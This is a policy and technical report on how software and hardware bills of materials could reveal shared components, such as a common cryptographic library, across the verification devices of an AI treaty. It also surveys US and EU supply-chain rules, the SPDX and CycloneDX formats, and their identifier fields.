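# Using software and hardware bills of materials to find shared components in AI treaty verification devices

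## Why layered verification needs to know what its devices share

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and of how they depend on one another. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists the parts in a device, who made them, and where. Companies and governments use both to find out what is inside products they did not build.

States that agree to limit how they develop or deploy AI will want to check one another's compliance, and several proposals for doing so put monitoring equipment inside data centres. These proposals combine different kinds of checks so that if one fails, the others still work. Inventories of the equipment's components could help test whether the others would still work, by showing where supposedly separate checks depend on the same part.

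### Two devices and one library

Suppose a treaty allows an inspecting party (the state or international body that does the checking) to place two instruments in the data centre of a host party (the state whose AI facilities are checked). One is a network tap, which copies data passing between AI chips, and the other is a power sensor, which logs how much electricity the chips draw. The inspecting party buys them from vendors in different countries because it expects that a fault in one product is unlikely to appear in the other. Each instrument signs its logs with a cryptographic key so that nobody in the data centre can alter them unnoticed.

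The tap's developers wrote their own logging program and added a ready-made package for secure messaging, which calls a cryptographic library to produce the signatures. The sensor's developers bought a communications module, and its maker had put the same library in the firmware, the stored software that starts a device or runs its low-level functions. If the library generated random numbers so poor that anyone who collected enough signatures could work out the signing key, the host party could forge the logs of both instruments.

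The library, the messaging package, the module and its firmware are all components. A component is any separately identifiable library, program, firmware image, chip or part that an inventory lists. For both vendors the library is a transitive dependency, meaning a component that a product uses only because another of its components needs it. Neither vendor chose the library, and both might overlook it if a customer asked what software the product contained. A sufficiently deep SBOM for each instrument would list the library by name and version. The HBOMs might show that both circuit boards carry the same microcontroller from one factory. Joining the inventories gives a dependency map, a graph of the components and suppliers that the instruments have in common.

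Real software has failed in much this way. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) gives the usual example, the Log4Shell vulnerability of December 2021. More than 10 million software projects contained the flaw through a hidden dependency, including cloud services, web servers and mobile applications. The survey also cites a World Economic Forum report in which 54% of large organisations named poor visibility into component dependencies as a key cause of major cyber incidents.

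### Six layers, "largely independent"

People who write about AI verification generally agree on combining checks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that every verification tool is imperfect, so states will often need combinations of tools that make up for individual weaknesses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares the methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes that another slice covers. This works as long as the holes are in different places.

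A much more detailed scheme comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND. They divide the job into four subgoals. The inspecting party has to establish

- that the AI work the host party declared really happened as declared;
- that this work complies with the rules;
- that the declared data centres did nothing else on a large scale;
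- that there are no large undeclared clusters of AI chips.

They define a verification layer as a set of similar mechanisms, one for each subgoal, and describe six such layers. A single layer in full working order could therefore verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | How it works | Equipment an inventory could describe |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | AI chips run only approved system software and sign records of what they computed | AI chips, their firmware, other processors in the cluster |
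| Off-chip network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, for comparison with the declarations | Taps, their enclosures, computers for the analysis |
| Off-chip analog sensors | Sensors record power draw and similar quantities; trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work and check that the totals add up | Sensors, their enclosures, computers for the analysis |
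| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Little or none |
| Interviews of personnel | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Little or none |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence through human, cyber and signals intelligence | None that an agency is likely to disclose |

Baker and colleagues call these approaches "largely independent". They took the mechanisms that looked plausibly robust and sorted them into sets that were disjoint "as much as possible", each with its own assumptions and trade-offs. This independence is between methods. A power meter and a network tap measure different things, so a trick that works on one may not work on the other. But sorting by method does not show whether the two devices contain the same chip.

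The paper lists untrusted supply chains among the obstacles to trusting AI chips, because the inspecting party may have good reason to distrust the companies that design and make them, especially between the United States and China. This is less of a problem for off-chip devices, since the inspecting party can choose suppliers and designs with security in mind. An appendix on the whole technology stack, from application software down to hardware, says that many mechanisms face "shared challenges, which may be amenable to shared solutions". A footnote there suggests running computations on devices from different suppliers, to catch a backdoor that only one of them contains. That remedy assumes that the suppliers do not themselves buy from the same source, and an inventory might show whether they do.

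An inventory can therefore describe the devices in the on-chip, network-tap and analog-sensor layers. The other three layers depend on people, and they fail through loyalty, intimidation or good counter-intelligence, none of which would appear in a parts list. These layers may still involve some devices. Baker and colleagues, for instance, imagine a supervised personal computer on which employees could check their employer's declarations, and an inventory could cover its components too.

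Some sharing is visible in the scheme's design, before anyone opens a device. Network taps and analog sensors both produce data that trusted computers have to analyse, so it seems these two off-chip layers would share one set of analysis machines unless the parties deliberately build two. For the second subgoal, checking whether declared models comply with the rules, the paper describes only one off-chip mechanism, which also runs on trusted computers. Tamper-evident cameras would monitor both the AI chips and the other verification equipment.

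### Common-mode failure

A common-mode failure is the failure of several layers at once from one cause. An attack tree shows why it is so damaging. The tree is a diagram with the attacker's aim at the top and the conditions for achieving it underneath, joined by AND (all must hold) or OR (any one is enough). A host party that wants to hide a violation from the three technical layers needs the chip features, the taps and the sensors all to fail, so the top of its tree is an AND.

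Write X₁, X₂ and X₃ for faults peculiar to each layer, and C for a fault in a component that all three contain, serious enough to defeat each of them. A layer fails if either its own fault or C occurs. Hiding the violation then requires

(C or X₁) and (C or X₂) and (C or X₃),

which simplifies to

C or (X₁ and X₂ and X₃).

The host party can break either three different things or only C, which makes C a single point of failure. Adding a fourth layer that also contains C would not make that second attack any harder.

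Some made-up numbers give the scale. Let each layer have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three coincide with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Now keep each layer at 10%, but let a flaw in a common library, with probability c = 0.02, account for part of it. The remaining risk peculiar to each layer is q = (0.1 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02), about 0.082, and the chance that all three fail is

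c + (1 − c)q³ ≈ 0.0205.

That is twenty times worse, although each layer on its own is as reliable as before. Separate reliability figures for the three devices would not show the change.

The 2% is arbitrary, but flaws in security components are common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies for confidential computing and for anchoring trust in hardware.

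The full scheme is safer than the three-layer tree because a host party that breaks C must still get past whistleblowers, interviewers and spies, who do not depend on the library. The paper rates the effectiveness of all three personnel-based layers as unclear, so it is hard to judge how much protection they add. It does point out that staff could expose an attempt to defeat the technical layers, because designing a hardware flaw or tampering with chips takes people who might talk. That probably helps more against a flaw the host party plants than against an accidental one that a few of its researchers find.

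A violator has to defeat only one of the four subgoals, and a rational violator will choose the one where detection is least likely. A component can therefore be a single point of failure for the technical layers if every technical mechanism serving one subgoal depends on it, even if it is not in every device. The analysis computers are an obvious candidate.

### Why the devices may end up alike

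Host parties will worry that a tap or sensor hides a spying function. To reassure them, Baker and colleagues propose designs that are the same across parties, as simple as possible, open-source and mutually vetted. Such vetting is slow and expensive, so a team that has one vetted operating system will be inclined to use it everywhere.

There are already hints that different verification devices may share components. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, discuss a security processor that would sit with an AI chip and support verifiable claims about the chip's use. They name three open-source projects that might go directly into it: OpenTitan, Caliptra and the operating-system kernel seL4. The RAND paper, discussing what technical mechanisms in general would need, also mentions seL4 as an example of an operating system with a formal proof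 of correctness.

Sharing a component like that may be the right choice, because one heavily audited kernel could well be safer than three obscure ones. But to match three independent layers that each have a 10% chance of failing, the shared kernel's chance of a fatal flaw must be no more than one in a thousand.

Aarne and Petrie also consider having two rival blocs each design and make a security processor to the same specification, with the device locking if the processors' outputs differ. Each bloc can then trust the device without trusting the other's chip. But they note that the mechanism comparing the outputs would still need a secure enclosure that both sides trust, and they suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. Even then, a mistake in the shared specification would affect both processors.

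A more radical approach tries to do without mutually trusted chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes such an architecture. In the version posted on the forum LessWrong, titled *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, both sides need to trust only analog parts that are open to inspection, while repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring secure the taps and the analysis environment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) pursues the same aim for the traffic in and out of an AI cluster. Its glossary includes parts that an HBOM in this area might list, such as optical splitters, network interface cards, and field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips whose internal connections the user programs after manufacture.

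Cross-checking removes the need to trust any one machine, but the machines can still share parts. Two computers that repeat each other's work will return the same wrong answer if both use the same faulty arithmetic library. A dependency map is therefore as useful for designs that rely on cross-checking as for the ones they would replace.

### A tool made for other purposes

Bills of materials were developed for manufacturing, software licensing and security rather than arms control. Zhang and colleagues trace the earliest ones to itemised engineering drawings for making weapons in the First World War. Software bills of materials (SBOMs) were first used for licensing. SPDX, a standard format that appeared in 2011, recorded the modules in a product and their licences. *TAIBOM* (2025) dates the formal SBOM to 2018, when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took up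 the idea to improve software security. Since then, a central use has been matching listed components against catalogues of known vulnerabilities. The US cybersecurity agency CISA introduced its hardware bill of materials (HBOM) framework in September 2023, amid concern about compromised parts in critical infrastructure. Rules in the United States and the European Union now call for SBOMs for similar security reasons.

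Extensions of bills of materials to AI have kept that purpose. Guidance from the G7 (2026) on SBOMs for AI presents them as an aid to managing vulnerabilities and cybersecurity risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency Supply and Demand Based Paths Toward AIBOMs* (2026) also bases its argument on supply-chain security. Both documents cover the make-up of AI systems but offer no plan for the equipment that would monitor those systems.

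Security teams use SBOMs and HBOMs to check whether a product contains a component with a known flaw, while an inspecting party would use them to check whether two products contain the same component, even if no one has yet found a flaw in it. Neither format prevents this, but the practice developed between suppliers and customers, and a host party may have reasons to mislead that an ordinary supplier does not.

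As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a proposal to apply SBOMs or HBOMs to AI verification devices. The RAND paper's table of ways to secure the technology stack includes open-source components, secure boot, microscopic scanning of chips, formal proofs and adversarial testing, but no component inventory. Any estimate of how well inventories would serve a treaty is therefore an inference from commercial practice.

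Most of the equipment also hasn't been built yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed the technical feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaty verification needs most are the least mature. The parties could still require an inventory in the first contracts for those mechanisms, which is easier than reconstructing one for a device already in service.

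## What governments already ask suppliers to provide

The inspecting party will probably buy network taps, sensors and analysis computers from companies that also sell to governments and regulated industries. If these companies already have to produce bills of materials, the inspecting party could ask for copies, and the treaty would not need to create a new duty. As of December 2026, it would get some software bills of materials by asking, but probably few hardware ones.

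| Buyer or regulator | Must the supplier have an SBOM? | Must it list hardware parts? | Who may see the inventory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies | Only if the contract asks | Only if the contract asks | The agency |
| US Golden Dome missile-defence programme | Yes | Yes | The Pentagon |
| US regulator of medical devices | Yes, for devices that can connect to the internet | No | The regulator |
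| EU market authorities, from December 2027 | Yes | No | The authorities, on request |

### US policy from 2021 to 2025

SBOMs entered US federal policy with President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021. NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance Under Executive Order (EO) 14028 Section 4e* (2022) explains that section 4(e) of the order told NIST, the US standards institute, to issue guidance on good practice. One of the ten items listed in that section, as quoted by the open-source software company Tidelift, is "providing a purchaser a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for each product", directly or on a public website. Because the item belongs to the instructions to NIST, it did not itself oblige suppliers to provide SBOMs. In July 2021 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the first "minimum elements", a baseline for what an SBOM should contain.

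The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in September 2022. Its memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain through Secure Software* (2022), let agencies use only software whose producer attested to following certain secure development practices. An agency could also require an SBOM if it judged the software critical enough, and the SBOM had to be in one of the formats listed in the minimum elements. Before asking for one, the agency had to consider whether another agency already held a suitable copy. OMB also told CISA to plan a government-wide repository for attestations and supporting records.

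M-22-18 defined software to include firmware and any product containing software, so a power sensor bought by a federal agency would have counted. But the mandatory part, the attestation, could not have revealed a shared component, because it described how a company wrote its software, preferably for a whole product line, and did not list the libraries inside. The tap vendor and the sensor vendor in the earlier example could both have signed truthful attestations while shipping the same faulty library.

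In January 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14144 (Federal Register, 2025) called for contract language that would require suppliers to send CISA machine-readable attestations, "high-level artifacts" to support them, and a list of their civilian federal customers. CISA would check a sample, and the National Cyber Director would publish the results. The order's section on software supply chains does not mention SBOMs, although M-22-18 had treated them as one kind of artifact.

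Five months later, President Trump removed the new duties on suppliers through Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), but kept NIST's work on secure-development guidance. ExecutiveGov reported that the White House removed the rules because they had put "compliance checklists over genuine security investments". The June order amended two earlier orders but did not change Executive Order 14028.

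### What M-26-05 changed

On 23 January 2026 OMB rescinded M-22-18 and a companion memorandum from 2023. The replacement, M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), leaves each agency to decide what assurance it needs.

Under the memorandum, agencies "shall continue to maintain a complete inventory of software and hardware". This is the only firm duty to keep an inventory, but the memorandum doesn't specify how detailed the inventory must be. An agency could probably comply by recording that it owns a certain model of network tap, without knowing what is inside. The memorandum also doesn't define "software". Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington, notes that the term may now cover less than it did in M-22-18, which expressly included firmware.

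Under the memorandum, agencies "may also choose" contract terms that require a producer to provide a current SBOM on request, but they do not have to. M-22-18 had not strictly required SBOMs either, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*. The rules on SBOMs therefore changed much less than the rules on attestations, which had been compulsory.

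The loss of coordination between agencies matters more to anyone who wants to compare inventories. Rescinding M-22-18 removed the rule on formats, the instruction to consider copies held by other agencies, and the mandate for a shared repository. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that agencies could now write their own SBOM and HBOM templates. Inventories that follow different templates will be harder to join into one dependency map.

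A footnote on cloud services advises agencies that ask a cloud provider for an SBOM to specify the "runtime production environment", meaning the live system rather than a test version. A treaty could usefully copy this by asking for an SBOM of the software installed on the device in the data centre, which may differ from the software on the developers' machines.

M-26-05 also criticises the old policy for neglecting threats from insecure hardware, and lists CISA's HBOM framework among several documents that agencies "can reference". Using the framework is optional, and the sentence about contract terms mentions only SBOMs. Randolph Barr, head of security at Cequence Security, argues in *SBOM Regs Rolled Back*, a collection of industry comments, that M-26-05's treatment of hardware makes HBOMs as critical as SBOMs, which seems too strong.

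US agencies are allowed to put SBOM terms in their contracts, so an agency buying verification equipment could require an SBOM without any new law. It could ask for an HBOM in the same contract. But a treaty drafter cannot assume that a supplier to the US government already has either document ready. A proposed rule that would add attestations to standard federal contracts, FAR Case 2023-002, has been open since 2023, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine doubts that it will move forward under the present administration.

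### The argument about burden

Vought called the old requirements "unproven and burdensome". Cyber Daily's *Trump administration rescinds 'unproven and burdensome' Biden-era secure software initiative* (2026) traces the phrase to a June 2025 White House fact sheet. Some people in the industry agreed, in comments collected in the same article. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust argued that self-attestation becomes a box-ticking exercise and does not change how producers behave. David Brumley of Bugcrowd complained of "compliance-by-paperwork" and recommended penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system.

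The best reply came from Steve Lipner, who directs SAFECode, an industry body for secure software development. He wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that his organisation had not found the attestation "especially burdensome". Any company with a mature security programme already produces the underlying records, and it only had to state that it followed the practices. One attestation was valid for the whole government. If every agency now writes its own requirements, vendors will spend time on custom paperwork instead of improving their software. Patrick Münch of the security firm Mondoo told Cyber Daily that the old directive had used federal purchasing power to set a common baseline, and called its loss a "step backward".

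The exchange is poor evidence of what an SBOM costs to produce, because neither side gave cost figures, most of the people quoted work for security vendors, and nearly all of them were arguing about attestations. But Lipner's point about duplication also applies to a treaty. If the tap, sensor and chip layers each have their own SBOM specification, a company supplying all three will have to do the work three times.

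The complaint about paperwork also applies to treaty verification, where it is more serious. A host government might press a supplier to leave a component out of an SBOM, so the inspecting party can't treat receiving one as proof of what is in the device.

### Rules for particular suppliers

Medical devices are under a firmer rule than other US products. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, requires manufacturers of internet-capable devices to give the regulator an SBOM when they apply to sell a device. This requirement is in a statute, so M-26-05 does not affect it. It is a useful precedent for a treaty because an inspecting authority receives the inventory before the device enters service.

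Defence buyers have asked for more, at least in their written requirements. In August 2024, the US Army adopted a policy of seeking SBOMs in most new software contracts. The broadest request is for Golden Dome, the planned US missile-defence system. According to *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors*, an October 2025 guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Pentagon's acting chief information officer issued 18 cybersecurity requirements for the programme in July 2025. Vendors must supply a complete bill of materials covering hardware, software, firmware, microelectronics, chemicals and raw materials. They must also identify suppliers throughout the supply chain and ensure that components are genuine.

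This is close to what an inspecting party would want for a verification device. It shows that a powerful customer can ask for all of it at once, but it does not yet show that vendors can deliver it. According to the same guide, SBOM requirements had not yet spread widely through government solicitations.

A proposed defence rule, DFARS Case 2022-D011, would stop the Pentagon from acquiring products that contain certain printed circuit boards from prohibited sources. Cohen notes in *The Tectonic Shift in Electronic Supply Chain Assurance*, an opinion piece from mid-2026, that the proposal deals much more with where the bare board came from than with the parts soldered onto it. Two verification devices could therefore satisfy the rule and still carry the same microcontroller.

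Cohen runs Cybord, which sells automated inspection of circuit boards, so he has an interest in stricter rules. In Cybord's data, the share of Chinese-origin components in electronics bound for AI infrastructure rose by nearly half in June 2026, after five months of decline. Cohen gives no starting share, so the change may be small in absolute terms. But if sourcing can shift that much in a month, an HBOM written for a product's first batch may be wrong for the next.

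### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

While the US was loosening its requirements, the EU made SBOMs a legal obligation. The Cyber Resilience Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Parts of it applied from 11 June and 11 September 2026, and all of it applies from 11 December 2027 (EU Monitor, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2024). The duty to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting took effect in September 2026 (Trent, *SBOMs Under Pressure*, 2026). The rules on technical documentation, including the SBOM, apply from December 2027.

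*SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, summarises the SBOM duties. Manufacturers must generate an SBOM in a common machine-readable format for every "product with digital elements" that they place on the EU market, and keep it up to date throughout the product's life. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can request it. Manufacturers don't have to publish it, so a customer that wants to see it will normally have to negotiate for access.

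For a treaty drafter, getting access to SBOMs may be easier than making them deep enough, because the inspecting party can make disclosure a condition of purchase. The act requires an SBOM to cover "at least the top-level dependencies". In the earlier example, the tap's list could stop at the secure-messaging package and the sensor's at the communications module. Both vendors would comply, but neither list would show the library the two devices share. The act's definition of an SBOM also covers only a product's software, so an SBOM would not reveal a shared chip.

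The act exempts products developed exclusively for national security or defence, so some verification equipment might fall outside it. Whether a verification device qualifies for the exemption could depend on who orders it. Its components are more likely to be in scope. The act's text mentions microprocessors and hardware security modules, which store cryptographic keys, among the products it covers.

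The same text could make some SBOMs public. Makers of certain "important" products may assess their own compliance if the product is free and open-source software and they publish its technical documentation, which includes the SBOM. Designers of verification devices tend to favour open-source components, as the RAND and Aarne–Petrie proposals did, so an inspecting party may find SBOMs for a few of these components already online.

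### Who signed the common guidance

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) is the nearest thing to an international standard for SBOM content. CISA and its partners published it on 29 July 2026 to replace the 2021 baseline. Eighteen agencies from 14 states put their names to it: Australia, Canada, Czechia, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Poland, Slovakia, South Korea and the United States. A European Commission department contributed, with a note that the document does not interpret EU law. The United Kingdom is not among them, although it joined the G7 guidance on SBOMs for AI two months earlier.

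The guidance adds data fields and calls for transitive dependencies as well as top-level ones, on the grounds that tools have improved since 2021. It does not create new requirements, so a drafter who refers to the 2026 document would get a deeper inventory than one who refers to the Cyber Resilience Act only if the contract makes the document binding.

It also cites guidance for software suppliers from Japan's economy ministry, technical requirements from Germany's information-security office, and guidelines from India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In. The Indian guidelines cover hardware, cryptography and AI as well as software. India is a signatory whose own guidance already treats SBOMs and HBOMs together, so it could be a useful partner for drafting a combined requirement.

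No Chinese agency signed the guidance, and it cites no Chinese standard, which could make it hard to use in a treaty between the United States and China. Both US executive orders of 2025 describe China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks, and the Chinese government may not want to adopt a document from the agencies responsible for countering that threat. The parties could copy the technical content into their own annex and leave out the title.

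Chinese manufacturers may have more experience with SBOMs than one would expect from the list of signatories. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products sold in the EU wherever they are made, so a Chinese maker of sensors or network equipment that sells there will need an SBOM from December 2027. That would give some companies in both rival states experience to build on, whether or not their governments have signed.

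### How many suppliers have an SBOM to hand over

ENISA surveyed organisations about SBOMs at the end of 2025 and received 334 responses. It found that 78% of respondents had started to adopt SBOMs, but most of these were at an early stage: 44% had a pilot or limited adoption, 25% used SBOMs broadly in their products, and 9% had a mature, fully automated process. The most common obstacle was completeness, which 62% named as a technical challenge. Some 17% used a proprietary format and 11% used no standard format.

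The Cyber Resilience Act seems to be driving much of the investment in SBOM tools and automation. Of the companies asked, 43% said the act had significantly accelerated their investment, another 29% said it had a moderate influence, and nearly 20% said it had none. These are companies' own accounts of their motives, but they suggest that a binding requirement with a deadline gets suppliers to prepare.

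The sample probably makes the industry look further along than it is. About 65% of responses came from organisations with more than 250 employees, and over 80% came from companies that the act directly affects. Only 4% came from Asia and the Middle East, so the survey provides almost no information about Chinese suppliers. Smaller firms are further behind. In ENISA's *SME CRA Survey Report* (2026), 67 of 194 respondents, about 35%, used an SBOM, according to the guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The guide describes even this as a best case, because the firms that answered were already paying attention. A specialised power sensor for AI data centres could easily come from a firm of this size. In October 2026, ENISA published an advisory to help smaller companies set up their first SBOM process.

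A vendor also depends on what its own suppliers disclose. ThreatCluster's *SBOM Adoption in 2026*, a summary of ENISA's main survey, reports that only 29% of organisations receive complete SBOMs from their suppliers. The sensor vendor in the example could be willing to list every component and still not know which library is in the module it bought. A treaty contract would need to require the vendor to get inventories from the companies further up the supply chain, and to report any it could not get.

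Treaty drafters who want complete inventories with the first verification devices should probably give suppliers about two years' notice. In ENISA's survey, 33% of respondents expected to take up to 12 months to reach the SBOM maturity that the act requires, 24% expected to need another six months, and 30% expected to need two years or more. ENISA's headline figure, that 79% will be ready when the act fully applies, appears to include most of that last group.

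## Choosing a format and the fields to demand

A supplier's SBOM will usually be in SPDX or CycloneDX format. Both formats can record the facts needed to find shared components, but a valid file in either format can still omit many of them. A treaty annex would therefore have to specify the required fields as well as the format.

### SPDX and CycloneDX

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, maintains SPDX (System Package Data Exchange). The SPDX project lists 3.0 as its current version and ISO/IEC 5962:2021 as its standard number, but the 2021 ISO edition covers version 2.2.1, according to *SPDX Specification V3.0*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. A draft ISO edition for 3.0 went to a 12-week ballot on 16 March 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute, ISS. A treaty that cited only the 2021 standard would specify version 2.2.1.

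OWASP, a software security foundation, develops CycloneDX with a technical committee of the standards body Ecma International. Version 1.7 is the second edition of the standard ECMA-424, which Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) describes as covering both software and hardware components. The CycloneDX project announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma to approve it in December. The new version can include both a supplier's conclusion and an independent auditor's, each attributed to its author. An inspecting party could use this to record its own findings next to the vendor's.

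SPDX is also expanding to cover hardware and supply chains in version 3.1. It published the first release candidate in January 2026 and warned that some features might still change (SPDX, 2026).

CycloneDX 1.7 is currently the easier choice for a treaty that requires software and hardware lists in one published standard. SPDX has a diplomatic advantage because ISO has published it as a standard, and both the American and Chinese standards bodies belong to ISO. Accepting only one format would force some suppliers to convert their files, so the annex should probably accept both and name the permitted versions.

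### One library in both formats

wolfSSL is a real cryptographic library for embedded devices, the kind of component a tap or sensor could contain. Ishikiriyama (2026), in *wolfSSL 5.9.4 Introduces Automated SBOM Generation for CRA Compliance*, explains how developers can produce an SBOM for it in both formats with one command after a normal build. The records below are illustrative and much shortened, with invented hash values. They show wolfSSL as a dependency of a messaging package like the one in the tap.

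In SPDX 2.3:

```
"packages": [{
  "SPDXID": "SPDXRef-wolfssl",
  "name": "wolfssl",
  "versionInfo": "5.9.4",
  "supplier": "Organization: wolfSSL Inc.",
  "checksums": [{"algorithm": "SHA256", "checksumValue": "9f2c..."}],
  "externalRefs": [{"referenceCategory": "PACKAGE-MANAGER",
    "referenceType": "purl",
    "referenceLocator": "pkg:github/wolfSSL/wolfssl@v5.9.4"}]
}],
"relationships": [{
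  "spdxElementId": "SPDXRef-messaging",
  "relationshipType": "DEPENDS_ON",
  "relatedSpdxElement": "SPDXRef-wolfssl"
}]
```

In CycloneDX 1.6:

```
"components": [{
  "type": "library",
  "bom-ref": "wolfssl",
  "name": "wolfssl",
  "version": "5.9.4",
  "supplier": {"name": "wolfSSL Inc."},
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..."}],
  "purl": "pkg:github/wolfSSL/wolfssl@v5.9.4"
}],
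"dependencies": [{"ref": "messaging", "dependsOn": ["wolfssl"]}]
```

CycloneDX and SPDX record the same content in different vocabularies. CycloneDX lists what each component depends on. In SPDX, every link is a separate statement with a named type, and Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, counts 76 relationship types in the new candidate, up from 59. SPDX can also describe single files and parts of files, called snippets (SPDX 3.0.1 specification, 2024).

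Converting from one format to the other can lose information. According to Anchore's *Format Conversion*, the documentation for the SBOM tool Syft, names, versions, licences, common identifiers and package relationships are reliably preserved, but details of the tool and the source may be lost. Hashes are not on its list of reliably preserved data. Anchore advises against chains of conversions. *A Landscape Study of Open Source and Proprietary Tools* (2024) adds that there is no one-to-one mapping between the formats, so converters can treat different fields as equivalent and produce inconsistent files.

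Agreeing on a single format would not remove the differences between tools. *SBOMproof* (2025) describes a program that translates one tool's SPDX files into SPDX files that another tool can use properly. This translation substantially increased the number of known vulnerabilities found. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, also found that SBOM tools are inconsistent when they generate SBOMs for different standards. The inspecting party should therefore keep the supplier's original file and treat any converted copy as a working version.

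### The 17 fields and six practices

CISA and its partners list 17 data fields in the 2026 minimum elements, ten of them new since 2021. Nine of the 17 describe the SBOM itself, and the other eight describe the components. The last column of the table is an inference about verification devices.

| Field | What it records | Use in finding shared components |
|---|---|---|
| Component producer | Who created the component | Essential |
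| Component name | The producer's name for it, with any alternatives | Essential as a fallback |
| Component version | Which release it is | Essential |
| Component identifiers | At least one identifier that software can look up | Essential |
| Component hash value | A fingerprint of the executable file | Essential |
| Component hash algorithm | How the author computed the fingerprint | Essential for comparing hashes |
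| Component dependency relationship | Which component needs which | Essential |
| Component licence | Terms of use | Little |
| SBOM generation context | Whether the data come from before, during or after the build | Essential |
| SBOM author | Who wrote the inventory | Shows whose word it is |
| SBOM author signature | Proof of who signed it and that nobody altered it since | Same |
| SBOM timestamp | When the author last changed it | Shows whether it is current |
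| SBOM version | Which edition of the inventory it is | Same |
| SBOM tool name | The program that generated it | Helps explain differences between inventories |
| SBOM tool version | The release of that program | Same |
| SBOM data format name | For example, SPDX | Needed to read the file |
| SBOM data format version | For example, 2.3 | Same |

The producer field replaces "supplier name", which CISA found ambiguous, particularly where distributors were involved. For example, AMD's *recipe-wolfssl* (2026), an SPDX file from June 2026, lists the supplier of the wolfSSL library as OpenEmbedded, a system for building embedded Linux software. A search by supplier would not link this record to a device whose SBOM names wolfSSL's own developers. CISA tells SBOM authors to name a single producer for each component and, for open-source software, to use the original project or the organisation that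 maintains it.

Version numbers don't reliably show whether two devices share a flaw. The AMD file gives the version as 5.7.2 but lists fixes for two vulnerabilities with 2025 catalogue numbers, so AMD's copy may differ from another vendor's 5.7.2. A flaw can also survive through many releases, so copies with different version numbers may share it. A search should therefore match the library first, then use the version to judge how similar the two copies are. The options the vendor switched on also matter, because a faulty feature does no harm in a device built without it. wolfSSL's generated SBOMs include these options.

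Generation context shows whether two inventories are comparable. If the tap vendor generates its SBOM from source code and the sensor vendor analyses its finished firmware, the source code may allow a range of versions of a library, while the firmware contains one particular version. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) also explains that some libraries enter only during the build. A list made from source code alone can miss them.

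CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. That definition seems to exclude compilers, the programs that turn source code into executable files, although a compromised compiler can put the same flaw in two devices. Reichmann and colleagues give the example of XcodeGhost, a doctored version of Apple's development software that inserted malicious code into the apps built with it. SPDX can record build tools. The AMD file, for example, lists seven other packages, including the compiler, as build dependencies of wolfSSL. A treaty would have to explicitly require that build tools be listed.

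The six practices for handling an SBOM are to list every component, mark missing information, correct errors promptly, issue a new SBOM with each build or release, use a machine-processable format, and deliver the file promptly to those who need it. The rule on new releases matters for verification devices because a firmware update could add the shared library to a device that did not have it before, so the inspecting party would want the new SBOM before it approves the update.

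### Package URLs, CPE names and hashes

A package URL, or purl, identifies a piece of software by where developers obtain it. In `pkg:github/wolfSSL/wolfssl@v5.9.4`, the parts are the source (GitHub), the owner, the package and the version. Ecma published the scheme as a standard, ECMA-427, in December 2025. Purls work well when both vendors took the component from the same registry. But vendors can get a C library from several places. If one gives a GitHub purl and the other gives a purl for a Linux distribution's package, a text comparison will find no match.

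Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) names list a vendor, a product and a version, and the US National Vulnerability Database uses them to identify which products a flaw affects. CPE names can match the same library across registries if both SBOM authors use the same vendor and product names. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) cautions that CPE suits whole products better than individual libraries, and that matching CPE names to package identifiers is often ambiguous or incomplete.

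The AMD file has no purl for wolfSSL and no hash of the package, and its CPE name has a wildcard in place of the vendor. Mind's *wolfssl*, a record for version 5.9.1 on the embedded-software firm's site, also lacks a purl but names the vendor in its CPE. A strict comparison of these identifiers would find no match, though a person would see "wolfssl" in both records.

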